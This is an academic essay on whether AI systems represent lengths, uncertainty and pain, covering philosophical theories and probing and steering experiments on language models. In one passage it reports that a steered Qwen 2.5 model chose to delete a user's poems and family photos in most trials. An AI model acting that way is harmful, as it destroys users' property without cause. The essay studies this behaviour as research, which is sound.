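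A language model's ability to convert units doesn't show that it represents lengths as lengths. A person who learns from a table that 1 dar equals 3.28 ligs can work out that 10 dars is more than 30 ligs without knowing whether these are units of length or weight. A language model is trained on much more than such a table, including statements that poles cast shadows and that a 3-metre pole won't fit upright in a room 2 metres high. Peacocke's account doesn't settle whether learning enough such facts amounts to representing a length as a length, because the account is about perception and the model isn't perceiving anything.

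Burge's wider theory leaves open the possibility that a system could represent quantities by learning from text. He holds that what a person's thoughts are about can depend on her relations to other people, through whom she has contact with the world. Someone can know that the Moon is about 384,000 kilometres away without measuring it herself, because astronomers have. But she has seen and walked other distances, so she already knows what kind of thing a kilometre measures. A language model trained only on text would have to learn everything, including what a kilometre measures, from other people's words.

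Causal relations to physical things may matter less for representing numbers than for representing lengths. Burge says in the interview that beliefs about mathematics depend mainly on successfully representing their subject matter, not on such relations. A model that adds 27 and 38 would therefore not need a camera to think about the number 65. But this reasoning applies only if the model already represents something, because it can't represent numbers successfully without representing them.

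### Functions from training

Other theories make it easier for a machine to represent. Dretske's and Millikan's theories combine a state's relation to the world with a function, which sets a standard the state can fail to meet. For Dretske, a state that reliably indicates something can acquire the function of indicating it through learning. Millikan appeals to natural selection and to how the rest of the organism uses the state. Shea combines the information a state carries with its role in the system, and accepts learning as one source of functions.

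Training a network might supply functions in a similar way. Suppose a robot has to open its gripper to the right width for each box. At first, one unit in its network happens to respond a little more to larger boxes, but the weight connecting it to the gripper is only 0.01. Raising the weight reduces the robot's mistakes, so training raises it to 0.8. The unit now controls the gripper *because* it varied with the size of the boxes. If it later responds to a small box as it usually does to a large one, it fails to do what training strengthened its connection for. The unit therefore has its own standard of error, even though the designers set one only for the gripper's movements.

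Training doesn't always determine what that standard is. If larger boxes were always darker in training, a unit that responded to darkness would have reduced the mistakes just as well. Someone who stresses how the robot uses the unit, as Millikan would, can say it represents size, since the gripper has to fit the box's size, not its shade, while someone who stresses what the unit detects can say it represents darkness. The same problem arises over whether a frog sees flies or only small black objects. With the robot, researchers can at least look at the training data and retrain it with large pale boxes.

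It is also unclear whether states that training never changed can have a function. Deverett and colleagues found that an agent could learn to reproduce intervals even when its recurrent network kept random weights. Training didn't shape that network's states, but it did shape the parts of the agent that used them, so the states could have acquired a function through their use, as a stone does when someone keeps it to hold a door open.

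A stranger consequence is that two identical networks could differ in what they represent. If someone typed in random weights that happened to match those of the trained robot's network, the copy would grip boxes equally well. But its units would have no history of helping to do so, and therefore no functions of this kind. Burge can't easily use this against the theory, because he too thinks that what a state represents depends partly on the history of the individual or its ancestors. On either view, researchers can't always tell what a network represents from its activations and weights alone.

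### Burge's objection and Schulte's reply

Burge thinks that theories based on function count too many systems as representing something. The grains in a root tip vary with the root's angle and probably have the function of helping the root grow downwards. A theory that requires only information and function would therefore seem to imply that the grains represent the angle, but Burge thinks that saying so would add nothing to the explanation.

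He also argues that the wrong kind of success shapes biological functions. Springle quotes his remark that "Evolution does not care about veridicality", meaning that natural selection favours animals that reproduce, whether or not they see accurately. But an engineer can train a network specifically for accuracy, for example by penalising the difference between its estimate of a distance and the true distance, so Burge's argument is less convincing for such a network than for an animal.

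Engineers don't always do this. Suppose a shelf in poor light is equally likely to be 2 metres or 3 metres away. Overestimating the distance could cause a crash, so training penalises the robot by 9 points per metre for estimates that are too long and only 1 point per metre for those that are too short:

| Estimate | Penalty if the shelf is at 2 m | Penalty if the shelf is at 3 m | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
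| 2 m | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2.5 m | 4.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 m | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |

The robot does best by always estimating 2 metres, which is wrong half the time. As with Burge's predator detector, a system can succeed without being accurate. A defender of functions could reply that the state represents "at least 2 metres away", which would be correct in both cases. But then the defender must explain why the penalties changed what the state represents rather than just making the robot cautious.

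Some of Burge's critics do not accept that functions are the wrong starting point. Vicente examines three of Burge's arguments against explaining representation by biological function and finds none of them convincing. In 2015 the philosopher Peter Schulte tried to answer the complaint that function-based theories count too many systems as representational. He added a requirement of perceptual constancy. On his theory, the grains in the root could have a function without representing anything if the root lacked perceptual constancy.

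Gross objects that Schulte's theory is circular, because Burge's notion of perceptual constancy already assumes representation. Schulte could avoid the circle by defining constancy without reference to representation. But the theory would then probably count the salmon as representing, along with any network that has a suitably invariant state. It would give a clear answer about machines only by giving up part of the restriction that Schulte borrowed from Burge.

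### A map made of text

A language model might represent lengths and places through structure, even if it has never encountered them. A map represents a coastline partly because the distances between points on the paper match the distances between points on the coast. A cartographer could draw the map entirely from sailors' written reports. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes suggest that Llama-2's activations for places have a similar arrangement, so a text-only model might contain something like a map.

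Matching structure isn't enough for representation, as the pole's shadow shows, and it is easy to find even between unrelated things. If you pair the heaviest of five books with the most northerly of five cities, the next heaviest with the next most northerly, and so on, the order of the books' weights matches the order of the cities' latitudes, but the books don't represent the cities. The philosopher Iwan Williams argued in 2025 that a matching structure in a language model could give the model's states content about the world only if the model uses the structure in a way that explains its success at a task.

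That can happen with places. If a model answers questions about which city is further north by comparing positions on its internal map, the map explains why it gets the answers right. Researchers could check this by moving one city on that map and seeing whether the answers changed to match. The books fail this test because nothing uses the order of their weights to answer questions.

But Williams also raises the difficulty that a text-only model's tasks seem to involve only text. Rome is slightly further north than New York. Suppose most people wrongly wrote that it was further south. A model trained to predict their sentences would succeed by repeating the mistake, so its success would depend on how people describe the earth and not on the earth itself. If engineers then trained it to give true answers, repeating the mistake would count as failure, and an accurate map would explain its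 success. The same arrangement of activations could therefore represent places in one model but only a pattern in people's writing in another. The case for representing places is stronger still for a model that plans journeys for real lorries, since wrong distances would make the lorries late whatever anyone had written.

Structure also matters to Peacocke. In *Interview of Professor Christopher Peacocke* (Zhao and Chen, 2020), he says that perception represents distances and directions by means of magnitudes in the mind or brain. A neuron's firing rate is an obvious candidate for such a magnitude. An ordinary computer may not contain one, because it stores activations as binary digits. No voltage in the chip has to double when an activation doubles from 2 to 4.

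If Peacocke required a physical magnitude that rises and falls with the distance, a network might represent distances on a chip that stored activations as voltages but not on a digital chip. That would be strange if the network gave the same answers on both. He could instead treat the activation itself as the magnitude, because changes in it explain changes in the network's output. By his own test, the activation is a better candidate than the invented figure for continents, because that figure explains nothing.

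### Only a useful gloss?

On a deflationary view, it is a mistake to look for a deep fact about whether the robot represents anything. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (Wu, 2026) describes Frances Egan's version, on which theorists attribute content to a state for explanatory purposes, and the content isn't an intrinsic property of the state. On her account, the computation is real, but talk of what the state represents is a gloss that helps people understand what the computation achieves.

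Suppose a network multiplies two numbers. In the robot, it multiplies the angle that a box fills by the distance to the box, which gives roughly the size of the box. In an accounts program, an identical network multiplies hours worked by hourly pay. The computation is the same, so on the deflationary view we can explain the difference by where people have installed the network and what they want from it. This fits the way engineers talk, since they rarely worry about whether a variable *really* represents wages. (Vicente reports that Burge uses "deflationism" for something else, namely the attempt to explain representation in terms of biological function.)

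Burge would reply that the difference isn't just in how people describe the network. He thinks an animal's relations to its environment help make its perceptual states what they are, and that psychologists discover what those states represent. A deflationist can accept that these relations exist but deny that they are anything more than a good reason for the gloss.

In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir argues that laptops and nervous systems compute partly because some of their physical magnitudes represent things, while stomachs, hurricanes and rocks don't compute because none of theirs represent anything. If he is right, a deflationist can't start with computation and add representation later as a gloss. But on Shagrir's view a machine can easily represent something, since an ordinary laptop already does, so his view gives little support to Burge's much narrower notion.

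### Does the explanation assume what it explains?

All these theories can explain what a state represents once a system has representations, but Wu thinks they have trouble explaining how a system gets its first one. Millikan's theory, for example, begins with mechanisms whose states natural selection favoured because the organism used them to guide its behaviour. In Wu's view, a system that can use its states this way is already organised as something that represents. Wu finds the same assumption in Dretske's learning period and in the kind of architecture Shea requires.

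Wu notes that Burge's account of objectification begins with sensory systems that can already form perceptual states, and that Burge is open about this. We therefore can't use the theory to determine when a network goes from merely responding to a quantity to representing it, though this isn't a flaw in a theory of how perception works.

The charge is less convincing against function-based theories. In the gripper example, the unit at first had almost no effect on the robot's behaviour. Training strengthened its connection because a stronger connection reduced mistakes. We can describe this process entirely in terms of weights, correlations and errors, without assuming that the unit already represented anything. Someone may still deny, as Burge would, that the robot's use of the unit makes it a representation, but that objection is about what the theory counts as representation and doesn't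 show that the theory assumed its conclusion.

Wu's notion of representation is more demanding. A state must stand for something, later processing must be sensitive to what it stands for, and the state must be able to be wrong in a way that registers in the system's own organisation, not just to an outside observer. The first two conditions are close to what the other theories are already meant to explain. The third goes further, and many simple animals might fail it. Wu calls a neural network's activations statistical encodings, because they capture regularities in the training data, and leaves open whether they also meet the three conditions.

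### One size signal, many answers

We can use the gripper robot to compare these positions. A box 30 centimetres wide fills 150 pixels of its camera's image at 2 metres and 75 pixels at 4 metres. A state in the robot's network combines image width with distance, and stays the same at both distances. When researchers change this state, the robot opens its gripper to a different width. The robot learned to use the state this way in training, and the state affects nothing else the robot does.

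| Position | Does the state represent the size of the box? | What else would matter |
|---|---|---|
| Burge | Invariance and use don't establish it | Whether explaining the robot's estimates requires the notion of accuracy |
| Peacocke | Possibly | Whether the box's size causes the state, and whether the network treats it as a length |
| Dretske | Yes, if learning gave the state its role because it indicated size | What the state indicated during training |
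| Millikan | Yes, if training can do the work of natural selection | What the gripper needed the state for |
| Shea | Probably | Whether the state's relation to size explains success at the robot's task |
| Schulte | Yes, if training gives the state a function and its invariance counts as constancy | Whether he can define constancy without assuming representation |
| Structural correspondence | Yes, if the robot exploits the match between the state's values and the sizes | Whether the order or ratios of the values affect what it does |
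| Egan | It may be useful to say so | What researchers want to explain |
| Wu | Undecided | Whether the robot itself can register a mistake about size |

Suppose someone knocks the robot's cameras farther apart, so it places a box at 1.67 metres when the box is at 2. It will estimate the box's width at 25 centimetres and open its gripper too little. A robot that could only fail and try again would give Wu and Burge little reason to change their answers. But a more sophisticated robot might detect the gripper hitting the box, correct its estimate of the size, and then correct its estimates of other distances. The robot would then register its own error, as Wu requires. Burge would have a better case for treating accuracy as part of the explanation, because a single mistake about distance would explain several failures and how the robot fixed them. Egan could accept this and still say that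 calling the state a representation is only a helpful way to describe what happened.

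## What does the distinction change in claims about AI confidence and pain?

Unlike a pole's height, a system's uncertainty or pain would be a state of the system itself, and having such a state is different from representing it. Someone torn between two answers is uncertain even if she never considers how uncertain she is, and a nurse can know how much pain a patient is in without feeling any. So a claim about an AI system's confidence or pain has to make clear whether the system is supposed to have the state or represent it.

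### Faded ink and scattered dots

When the ink on a letter fades, the reader should be less sure what it says. The faintness of the ink varies with how uncertain she should be, but it doesn't represent her uncertainty. Similarly, blurring a picture of a pole can weaken the response of an edge-detecting unit in an image network and make the pole's height harder to estimate. The weak response then goes with uncertainty about the height, but a sharp picture of a pale pole might produce an equally weak response.

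Walker, Pohl and colleagues (2023) explain in *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* that uncertainty is harder to study than most quantities because it is a property of an observer's beliefs about the world. An experimenter can't measure it directly and has to estimate it from what the observer sees or does. In one experiment they describe, people saw dots scattered around a hidden point and had to say where the point was. When the dots were more widely scattered, the task was harder and activity in an early visual area of the brain was higher. But the scatter is visible, so the activity may have been a response to the scatter rather than to the uncertainty.

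Changing the number of dots can separate the two. If the dots fall at random around the point, the typical error of the best estimate is the spread of the dots divided by the square root of their number:

| Spread of the dots | Number of dots | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 cm | 4 | 2 cm |
| 8 cm | 16 | 2 cm |
| 8 cm | 4 | 4 cm |

The second and third clouds have the same spread, and the first and third have the same number of dots. Activity that follows uncertainty should be the same for the first two clouds and different for the third. Walker and colleagues call this kind of evidence specificity, meaning that the activity still follows uncertainty when the researcher holds a competing feature fixed.

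For invariance, they cite a study in which people sorted objects sometimes by shape and sometimes by colour. The same brain activity tracked people's uncertainty about whichever feature mattered. For functionality, they look for behaviour that ought to depend on uncertainty. Suppose a robot's camera measures the distance to a shelf as 2 metres, with a typical error of 0.1 metres, and its sonar measures it as 2.3 metres, with a typical error of 0.2. The best estimate weights each reading by one over the square of its typical error, which gives 2.06 metres. If fog raises the camera's typical error to 0.4 metres, the best estimate moves to 2.24. A robot that shifts its estimate this way when the error changes is using something that varies with uncertainty.

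The robot may still not represent uncertainty. Fog might just dim the camera's signal, and the robot might give less weight to dim signals. If so, a lamp that brightened the fog would make the robot give the camera too much weight and perhaps hit the shelf. Burge would ask whether calling the robot overconfident explains the crash any better than saying that it gives more weight to bright signals.

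A more demanding test keeps the picture the same. Neurons fire partly at random, so the same picture can leave an observer more uncertain on one occasion than on another. Walker and colleagues describe studies in which the uncertainty researchers read from activity in the visual cortex predicted behaviour even when the picture didn't change. No feature of the picture can explain that, but something else inside the observer, such as attention, could.

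### Reading a language model's confidence

A language model gives each possible next token a probability. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might give "Canberra" 60 percent and "Sydney" 30 percent. This spread is a kind of uncertainty, but it doesn't follow that anything in the model represents that uncertainty. The spread also depends on wording. A model might give 50 percent each to "Canberra" and "The" because it could also answer "The capital is Canberra", even if it would never name another city.

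A researcher could instead train a probe to predict from the activations whether the model's answer will be right. But the probe might succeed by detecting how obscure the topic is, since a model is likely to answer less accurately about small towns than about capital cities. To check, the researcher could ask for a small town's population, then add the figure to the prompt. This should make the model less uncertain, though the town is just as obscure. Adding a second, different figure should make the model more uncertain again. If the probe's predicted chance of error falls and then rises, the probe is detecting more than obscurity. The researcher could then alter the state that the probe reads and see whether the model becomes more likely to look the answer up while its best guess stays the same.

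Being right is also different from being certain. A model may confidently give a wrong answer to a question that invites a common misconception. A probe that learned to recognise such questions would predict the model's mistakes well but its confidence poorly.

Asking the model how sure it is raises a different problem. People often judge such reports by calibration. A model is calibrated if it is right 80 percent of the time when it reports 80 percent confidence, and likewise for other percentages. Suppose a model answers 500 easy questions, all correctly, and 500 hard ones, 60 percent of them correctly. If it reports 80 percent confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated over the whole set, but its reports don't vary with its uncertainty.

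Even reports that do vary may not come from the state that a researcher has found. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) tested this for pain rather than confidence. The researchers injected a pain state into language models' activations. The state changed the models' behaviour, and the researchers could still decode it at the point where the models formed their answers. They could also train a model to name the state without error. But without such training, the models reported it more often than matched controls did in only one case, by 2.2 percentage points. So a researcher who finds a confidence state shouldn't assume that a model's stated percentage depends on it. She would have to change the state and see whether the percentage changed too.

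It is also less obvious what would make a representation of uncertainty accurate. Walker and colleagues point out that an observer's uncertainty depends on her assumptions about how the world produces what she sees. If her assumptions are wrong, a state could correctly represent how uncertain she is but not how uncertain she should be. Anyone who says a model misrepresents its uncertainty needs to say which of the two the state is supposed to match.

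### Giving up a point to avoid pain

Claims about AI pain have come partly from a game. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) told language models to choose 1, 2 or 3 and to get as many points as possible. Each number earned that many points, but choosing 3 would also bring "a momentary feeling of pain". The researchers gave the intensity of the pain either as a number from 1 to 10 or in words, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". A model could avoid the pain by choosing 2, but would earn one point less. In another version, choosing 2 would bring pleasure.

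They tested nine models and ran each prompt 50 times. Without any pain or pleasure, every model chose 3 every time. With pain, the models differed a great deal:

| Model | Pain given as a number | Pain described in words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Switched from 3 once the pain was bad enough | Switched |
| Command R+ | Switched | Switched, but went back to 3 for "excruciating" |
| GPT-4o | Switched | Avoided worse pain more often, without a clear switch |
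| Llama 3.1 405B | Avoided worse pain more often, without a clear switch | Took the points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 | Avoided all pain | Avoided all pain |

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each extra point of pain multiplied the odds of choosing 3 by about 0.06. Odds of 10 to 1 at one level would become 0.6 to 1 at the next, so the chance of choosing 3 would fall from 91 percent to 38 percent.

These choices show that some models are sensitive to descriptions of intensity. They are weaker evidence that the models represent amounts of pain, because some models order the descriptions strangely. Claude 3 Opus refused to play in more than three-quarters of runs when the pain was "extremely intense", but in fewer than a tenth when it was "excruciating". Command R+ seemed to treat "extremely mild" pleasure as better than "mild" pleasure. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) suggest in *Beyond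 Mimicry* that the word "extremely" may cause such results.

Mikaelson and colleagues also replaced pain with things that could actually happen to a model, such as deletion, shutdown or a loss of computing power, and replaced pleasure with free time. They included an intensity of 0, at which the prompt mentioned deletion but none would occur, to test whether models were reacting only to the word. Of 48 combinations of model and outcome, 23 showed a statistically significant relation between intensity and choice, but only four or five (the paper gives both figures) met the researchers' standard for coherent preferences.

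### Pain, or the number 7?

Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, looked inside one model, Gemma-2-9B-it, as it played the points game. Its choices hardly varied with the amount of pain or pleasure. When the prompt gave pain as a number, the model never chose 3 in 498 usable answers, whether the pain was 1 or 10. It gave up a point for pleasure in 486 of 497 answers when the prompt gave the pleasure as a number, but in only one of 400 when the prompt described it in words. So it would usually give up a point for a pleasure rated 1 out of 10 but almost never for an "exhilarating" one, which is hard to explain if the model was comparing amounts of pleasure.

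Linear probes nevertheless predicted the intensity of the pain from the model's activations, with an R² of up to 0.80 at the end of the prompt. This is weak evidence because Bianco and Shiller scored the probes on the same prompts they had used to fit them, and because the prompts contained the numbers. The probes may have detected a state for the numeral 7, for example, which would be present whether the 7 in the prompt ranked pain or counted plums.

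Bianco and Shiller also pushed the activations along the direction from pain to pleasure. Before the push, the model favoured 2 over 3 by 78 percent to 22 percent, counting only those two answers. A very large push towards pleasure raised the figure for 2 to about 90 percent, and an equally large push towards pain lowered it to about 42 percent. Small pushes had almost no effect. They say the effect was in the expected direction, which is true when 2 brings pleasure. But when 3 brings pain, a state for worse pain should make the model avoid 3, and the push towards pain made it lean towards 3.

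Some changes to the game would help to separate amounts of pain from words and numerals:

| Change | Choices that follow the amount of pain | Choices that follow the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the scale, so that 10 means no pain | Accept 9 and avoid 2 | Avoid 9 and accept 2 |
| Describe injuries without using words for pain or intensity | Avoid the more painful injuries | Show no consistent order |
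| Replace the pain with a harmless blue light of the same rank | Take the points at every rank | Switch at the same rank as before |

A researcher would then need to find a state that varied with the amount of pain, change it, and see whether the model's choices changed as predicted, both in the game and in another task, such as recommending a painkiller. The strange order that Claude 3 Opus gave to the descriptions could help with this test. If a model also recommended a weaker painkiller for "excruciating" pain than for "extremely intense" pain, and correcting one state fixed both mistakes, a single error about the amount of pain would explain them, which is the kind of explanation Burge asks for.

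### A direction for pain

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for a state that distinguishes pain from similar things. In each of 25 language models, they subtracted the average activations for sentences about fear, anger, bad events, harmless sensations and neutral topics from the average for sentences about pain. The resulting direction separated the two groups well in every model. It responded less to sentences about painless injuries than to sentences about pain, but more than it did to the other controls, so it partly follows injury.

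The direction responded when a user insulted or manipulated the model, but not when the user was suffering. Of 21 kinds of conversation, those in which the user had something like a kidney stone or a broken arm scored lowest. So the direction doesn't simply follow how much pain a conversation describes. The researchers also didn't build it by comparing mild pain with severe pain, so it is better evidence that the model distinguishes pain from other things than that it represents amounts of pain.

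Adding the direction to the activations also changed what models did, but not in the way one might expect of pain. The researchers trained versions of the model Qwen 2.5 to stop denying that they had feelings, then offered them two buttons, one that would relieve their pain and one that did nothing. The version with 32 billion weights chose relief 86 percent of the time without the pain direction, but only 56 percent of the time with it. With the direction added, it also chose to delete the user's poems and family photos over doing nothing in 75 percent of trials, though this brought no benefit. It did so in 13 percent of trials when a random vector of the same size was added, and never when nothing was added.

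Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that the direction doesn't make the model seek relief. They suggest that it might resemble the pain of animals that can't escape and have stopped trying, but they also think the push may simply overload the model's decision-making. The second explanation fits another of their results. When asked which button was better to press and which was worse, the model under the push gave the harmful one as its answer to both questions on 52 percent of prompts.

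### Why representing pain isn't feeling it

A model that passed every test for representing amounts of pain might still be like the nurse, who knows that a patient's pain is 8 out of 10 and chooses a drug accordingly. Keeling and colleagues allow that the models in their study may represent how strongly pain motivates people and use this to imitate human choices, without being motivated by pain themselves. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds that a model can represent fear while attributing it to a fictional character or a user. It calls for evidence of states that track the system's own history and circumstances, beyond the emotion concepts in its training text.

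Failing the tests wouldn't show that a system feels nothing, either. A baby with a burnt hand is in pain but can't rate it from 1 to 10. Keeling and colleagues also note that a model which avoids all pain may have a graded representation that safety training prevents it from acting on. In the game, the model only reads that it will feel pain, so a system that could feel pain might ignore the threat because it didn't believe it.

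More fundamentally, these tests can't settle the matter because philosophers disagree about whether pain is a representation at all. For Burge, the painful quality of a pain represents nothing, though its felt location often does. Adams and Maher illustrate the contrast he has in mind with a man hunting scorpions. When the man swings his net at a plastic scorpion, his visual experience is inaccurate. He then sits down on a real one. His pain may be sharp, but they say it would make no sense to call it accurate or inaccurate.

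Other philosophers think that pain does represent something. Tagliabue and colleagues mention theories on which a pain is a perception of a disturbance in the body, or represents the disturbance as bad for the person. These theories can simply explain pain felt in a lost hand, since the pain represents a disturbance where there is no hand. Burge can reply that only the felt location is mistaken. He can add that a doctor who finds nothing wrong with an aching back doesn't conclude that the patient only seems to be in pain. A defender of the representational view can agree that the pain is real and say that it represents damage that isn't there.

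The representational view also explains why pain is a guide to injury. This supports the view less than it seems to, because a state can vary with an injury, and be useful for that reason, without representing it. On another theory, pain is a command to protect part of the body. Commands aren't accurate or inaccurate, so on this theory pain wouldn't count as a representation in Burge's sense.

These theories differ on what evidence would show that a machine isn't in pain. If Burge is right, a system could in principle be in pain even if none of its states had accuracy conditions, so finding no representations in it wouldn't rule pain out. If pain is the perception of a bodily disturbance, a system that represented no such disturbance couldn't be in pain. That would count against pain in a language model trained only on text, however well it ranked descriptions of pain. A robot that detected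 damage to its own arm would be a better candidate, but it would have to represent the damage and not just respond to it.
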